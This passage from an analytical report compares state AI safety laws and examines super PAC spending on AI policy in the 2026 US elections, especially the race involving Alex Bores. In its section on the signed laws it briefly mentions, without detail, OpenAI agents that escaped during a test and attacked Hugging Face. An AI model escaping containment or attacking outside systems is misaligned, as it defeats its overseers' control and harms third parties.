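| SB 1047 | Starting point | Yes, after August | Artists, a union, women's groups | Veto |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Anthropic, the governor's experts | Law |
| RAISE Act | No | Yes | Parents; two AI companies at the end | Weakened law |
| Federal freeze, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, but the compromise failed | Republican governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups | Freeze defeated |
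| Utah's HB 286 | No | Already mild | None strong enough to outweigh the White House | Bill died |

Concessions seem to explain the two state laws better than rebuttals do, and allies seem to have mattered most in the Senate, but four famous fights and Utah can't establish this. The effects of concessions and allies are hard to separate, because companies tend to endorse a bill after getting changes to it. The cases also influenced each other. Newsom's veto led to the report behind SB 53, and SB 53 gave Hochul a text to copy, so New York's law is not independent evidence that the California approach works. Even if each of the four fights had been a coin toss, supporters of state rules would have had a 31 per cent chance of winning at least three.

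A better study would start with every state bill on the largest AI models, including those that died in committee without press coverage. Researchers would record each bill's duties, supporters and amendments before looking at what happened to it. They could then compare bills that had similar duties but different supporters, since the well-known cases allow few such comparisons.

### What the signed laws left out

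A count of signatures gives supporters two victories in 2025. The texts show how much of the original demand survived.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
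| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. SB 53 allows $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's main duties. A fine that small won't change the decision to release a product worth billions, though it may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity.

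SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the state fine a company for failing to publish its plan, breaking it or hiding an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. After the August amendments, SB 1047 would have allowed fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

The largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was a limit on models that companies use only in-house. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from using a model, even in-house, for anything beyond training and reasonable testing if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For in-house use, SB 53 only requires large developers to give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks. Even SB 1047's ban might not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during a test.

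## Answering campaign money in an election

In November 2025 a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The network spent about $8 million against him, and groups that favour stricter rules spent more than twice as much to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. People on both sides called the outcome a success, and they argued again over the results in November.

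### The two networks

Leading the Future, the network that attacked Bores, began in August 2025. It wants one national AI framework that would override stricter state laws. Its founders copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of researcher Molly White's spending tracker. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together.

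Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. They want stronger safeguards and object to any federal freeze on state laws that doesn't replace them with adequate federal rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
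| Arm that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known sources of money | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its employees |

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, and reporters often call Public First "Anthropic-funded". However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Public First Action still supplied about three-quarters of the money that the network's Democratic arm raised, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, a page in another spending tracker. Voters can't find out who provided that money. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly, since a nonprofit that has one donor's money for education can spend more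 of its other donors' money on elections. Gifts from individuals are easier to trace. Transformer's *Public First* shows that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network's lead super PAC and that five other Anthropic employees gave it about $2.2 million.

Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. The group announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs have disclosed only about $81 million. The rest may be pledges or money for the nonprofit. A complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleges that American Mission and Think Big hid who they were paying by sending over 90 per cent of their spending through new Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026).

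### Why the advertisements left out AI

One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and praised him for promoting American technology investment, but Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it didn't mention AI directly. Three months later, the AI and cryptocurrency industries ran advertisements in Illinois's Democratic primaries that promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to the industries that had paid for them, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

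Leaving AI out of campaign ads makes sense if the aim is to elect allies rather than change minds about AI. Most voters rank AI well below prices, and many dislike it, so a thirty-second ad about a national AI framework would be wasted. The candidate knows who paid for the ad even if viewers don't. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what happens to people who propose AI rules.

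It also means that election results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Think Big spent about $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won her Illinois primary, and about $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. If voters in both races mostly saw promises to oppose Trump, neither result shows what they thought of AI policy.

The coverage of Illinois also shows the need to check news reports against the filings. AP wrote that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million against Jackson, which would have made his race a direct fight between the networks. But Transformer's list of the committee's spending doesn't include him.

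### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary winner is almost certain to take the seat. Bores joined a crowded race there in October 2025. When Leading the Future targeted him a month later, it promised to oppose politicians nationwide who got in the way of American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Beating him would be a warning to other legislators.

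The network usually doesn't mention AI, but an early advertisement said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports.

Bores treated the attack as an endorsement. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that he appreciated his opponents' directness and that they sounded "terrified" he would stand up to them. Weigel thought the attack had helped the campaign, because Bores had been nowhere near the lead and was now the first target of a $100 million fund. Bores had little name recognition, and the attack gave him publicity that would have been hard to buy.

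It also helped him find donors. By early June, employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had made 122 contributions to Bores, totaling about $357,000, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. OpenAI employees gave $57,500 of that while their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks. Some of these donors would presumably have supported Bores anyway because he wrote an AI safety law.

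The super PACs that came to his aid spent far more.

| Committee | Backer | Position on Bores | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency investor | For | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | Independent of both networks | For | At least $0.6 million |

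Published totals differ partly because they count different groups. Reports that give $15 million for Bores count only Public First, and reports that give $19 million count every AI super PAC on his side. Rogelberg's $27 million adds the $8 million spent against him. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks and seems to use a lower figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC, close to the $13.2 million in Citation Needed's *Public First*. The two trackers may treat late or amended filings differently. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent "over $10 million", about $2 million more than Think Big reported.

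In March, both networks said their spending was working, and each cited a poll as evidence. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported the poll results. By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million opposing Bores, and the other side had spent about $600,000 supporting him.

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll |
|---|---|---|
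| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. If each poll had asked 500 people, sampling error would rarely make their figures for Bores differ by more than 5 points, and they differ by 9. The pollsters may have made different assumptions about who would vote, or one may have described the candidates before asking for a preference. Campaigns can also commission several polls and publish only the one they like. A third poll, for George Conway's campaign, also put Bores at 11 per cent. Neither network's poll was a good forecast, since Lasher won in June with 39 per cent.

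### Who won in New York

Kovacevich offers the simplest reading, that Leading the Future succeeded because it wanted Bores to lose and he did. When safety advocates described the result as a moral victory, Kovacevich told Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". He also thinks Public First wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation, which it couldn't do after Bores lost.

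Safety advocates think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of the pro-regulation group Encode says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The day before the vote, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reached a similar verdict in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Piper (2026) argues that Fairshake could frighten politicians because hardly any voters care about cryptocurrency, while people increasingly care about AI.

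Calvin's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Little-known candidates who run serious campaigns usually gain support as the vote approaches. Leading the Future's own poll put Lasher at 6 per cent in March, and his support grew more than sixfold without an AI super PAC backing him. Bores also had $19 million of advertising in his favour, so his rise doesn't show that the attacks annoyed voters.

The backfire theory is stronger as a claim about the decision to attack Bores than as a claim about the advertisements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advertisements lowered Bores's support by 3 points among people who saw them, but the fame and money he gained from being a target added 8 points. The advertisements would have worked as intended, but Leading the Future would still have done better to leave him alone. The super PACs supporting him probably wouldn't have spent anything like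 $19 million on a state legislator whom nobody was attacking.

Other factors may have mattered more than either network. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite and that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher once worked, put $10 million behind him. Lasher didn't owe his victory to the light-touch side, and on election night he told both sets of AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

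The result may be worse for the industry than a Bores victory. Lasher wants a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores didn't support. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested it wasn't crazy to think Leading the Future should have backed Bores. If the network's aim was to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, its $8 million only helped one supporter beat another.

Public records could settle part of this argument, because campaigns report the dates of larger donations. A researcher could count new donors to Bores in the weeks before and after November's announcement and compare the change with Lasher's and Schlossberg's. Repeated interviews with the same voters would show whether people who remembered the attacks moved towards Bores or away from him. The best evidence would come from the networks, if either had withheld its leaflets from a random group of households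 and compared how those households and the ones that received leaflets intended to vote.

### What political advertising usually does

Most advertisements persuade very few people. "The Small Effects of Political Advertising" (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, seeing one advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could have been chance. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones.

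Results from real campaigns are no more encouraging for donors. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most of these experiments tested canvassing, telephone calls and mail, so they are less informative about television. In a general election, most voters already get the information they want from the party label. Kalla and Broockman found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters lack that label.

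John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising had much larger effects in contests for lower offices than for president, presumably because voters know less about the candidates. Their paper, "The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections" (2022), compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising.

The effects don't last, however. In 2006 a Texas governor's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different cities. "How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?" (2011) reports a large rise in support that mostly disappeared within about a week. On that evidence, any effect of Think Big's early advertisements on Bores's reputation was probably gone by June, unless later advertisements renewed it.

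In a race with several candidates, an attack can also help someone other than the attacker. "Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning" (2023), by Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari, reports an experiment during an Italian mayoral election. When one candidate attacked another, the main beneficiary was a third who had stayed out of it. Lasher was in that position in New York, so if the same thing happened there, the attacks helped the candidate who wanted to stop data centres.

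### What the win rates in November measured

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress in the midterms, and 10 (59 per cent) won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 (85 per cent) won. These counts come from NDTV Profit, which noted two races without a result, including a Senate race in Mississippi where Leading the Future supported the Republican incumbent. Wins in both could raise Leading the Future's total to 43 (90 per cent).

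Those win rates are weak evidence that the networks' spending worked, because the networks didn't choose their candidates at random. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that candidates in safe seats win 97 per cent of the time, candidates in close races win half the time, and advertising has no effect. A network that backs 37 safe candidates and 11 in close races should expect about 41 wins out of 48. One that backs 3 safe candidates and 14 in close races should expect about 10 out of 17. The real rates could therefore have occurred even if neither network changed any votes.

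In an analysis for The Intercept published five days before the election, Sledge found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He interprets this as a retreat by an industry that had discovered how unpopular it was, and campaign-finance experts he interviewed agreed.

That may be right, but research also suggests that money helps candidates most in primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, attributes a similar reason to Leading the Future, which considered primaries better for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI. That doesn't explain the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Advertising for a candidate who will win anyway can't change the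 result, though it may earn the winner's goodwill.

The 5 per cent figure is also slightly out of date because of late spending in one race. Two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Citation Needed later put the total at $5.2 million. That is about 8 per cent of everything the two networks' committees reported spending directly, so the final share for contested races was probably higher than Sledge found. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

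Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), but one loss can't show this. Republicans lost almost every close race, including races where AI was hardly an issue. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and a war with Iran.

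Sherrod Brown's two Senate races in Ohio show why it is risky to infer the power of money from election results. The super PAC Fairshake spent $40 million against him in 2024 and he lost, which helped persuade AI investors to copy its methods. In 2026 it spent $64 million against him, but by then the national mood had turned against Republicans, and he won. The 2024 result was probably always weaker evidence of Fairshake's power than the investors believed.

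The Democratic surge affected Public First too. Its Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer in a Florida primary and $740,000 attacking his rival, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Singer then lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. The very good year for Democrats is enough to explain that result, though it could be counted as a win for light regulation.

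Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Rutinel had made his work on AI central to his campaign, so his victory shows that a candidate can talk about regulation and win, at least in a year like 2026, though not that doing so gained him votes.

A fairer test would start from each district's previous vote and the national swing. If a district favoured Republicans by 6 points last time and the country moved 8 points towards Democrats, the Democrat should win by about 2. A researcher could then check whether candidates with a network's support beat this benchmark by more than similar candidates without it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because super PACs choose candidates using private polls that researchers don't have.

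Ballot measures show voters' views on one part of the subject more directly than candidate elections do, since voters don't have to weigh AI against a candidate's party or views on prices. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. But as with the polls, people who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support rules on AI models.

### Donors who left

Brockman withdrew his second $25 million in September, which NDTV Profit attributes to intense opposition from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. If so, the network lost three times as much in donations by attacking Bores as it had spent on the attack.

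But three months passed between the primary and the withdrawal. The Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's warning and Sam Altman's support for a slowdown all came in that time, and any of them would have made it awkward for OpenAI's president to keep funding a campaign against AI rules. Carson had claimed in June that pressure from Public First was already making OpenAI keep its distance from the network, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

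Losing the donation hurt Leading the Future's reputation more than it hurt its advertising. The network still had just over $20 million at the end of the election, so a lack of money wasn't the reason it stayed out of close races. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The Democratic donor Ron Conway broke with the network in mid-October and said he wouldn't give again. He had contributed only $500,000, but he was its sole named Democratic funder, which mattered to a group that called itself bipartisan. He had also cut ties with Fairshake in 2024, when it backed the Republican running against Brown (Gerut 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*). His departure may therefore reflect a general dislike of paying to defeat Democrats rather than a change in his views on AI.

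### What the money bought from politicians

Byron Donalds is the clearest case of a candidate accepting a political network's help but rejecting its policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him for governor of Florida. He won, and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose.

Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who got about $1.1 million, is a less clear case. He said after the election that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. This is not necessarily a defeat for his backers, because Leading the Future also wants a federal framework and McAdams could still vote for a permissive one. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received almost $600,000, talked about preserving American innovation and competitiveness, much as the network would have wanted. He may have attracted the money because he already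 held those views.

The same caution applies to Public First. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat it helped through a close primary with $1.6 million, promised in November to regulate chatbots and require transparency from AI developers. She already led a House Democratic commission on AI, so her promise doesn't show what the money changed.

Leading the Future's main purpose in New York was to frighten other legislators, and there is little sign that it did. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's failed AI bill, attacked AI super PACs and technology "oligarchs" in his campaign for the state Senate and won his primary on the day Bores lost. After the midterms, Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats, said protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. But all three were already critics of the industry. The legislators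 most likely to be frightened are those who hadn't yet taken a position, and if one of them decided not to introduce a bill, there would be no record of it.

Researchers could look for signs that the threat of super PAC spending deterred legislators from backing AI bills by comparing the number of bills and co-sponsors before and after November 2025, particularly among legislators who were planning to run for higher office and had the most to fear. Confidential interviews would also help. An increase in bills wouldn't rule out deterrence, because public alarm about AI was also rising and might have produced an even larger increase without the threat.

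The network's behaviour suggests it didn't think the attack had gone well. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. On election night, it expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails" in a statement that didn't mention him. In March, its co-founder Josh Vlasto had praised leaders who would choose innovation over "doomerism".

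Some politicians may now see the network's support as a risk. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), which 13 other organizations joined, urged several Democrats in Congress, including Jimmy Gomez of California, to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that wants strict AI rules, later spent money opposing Gomez and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him in November. A good year for Democrats doesn't explain why a Democratic incumbent lost, but he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and one race isn't enough to show that the endorsement hurt him.

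Candidates who face this kind of money can learn from Bores even though he lost. He named the people paying for the attacks, as research by Ridout, Franz and Fowler suggests he should, and explained what they wanted. He was also unusually lucky to have a rival network willing to outspend his opponents by more than two to one. Most state legislators who write an AI bill can't count on that, and one who is already well known would gain less from the publicity.

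Leading the Future can stop a law it dislikes without winning many close races. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to block it. The same rule also hinders the network's main goal, because a law overriding state AI rules would normally need 60 votes too.
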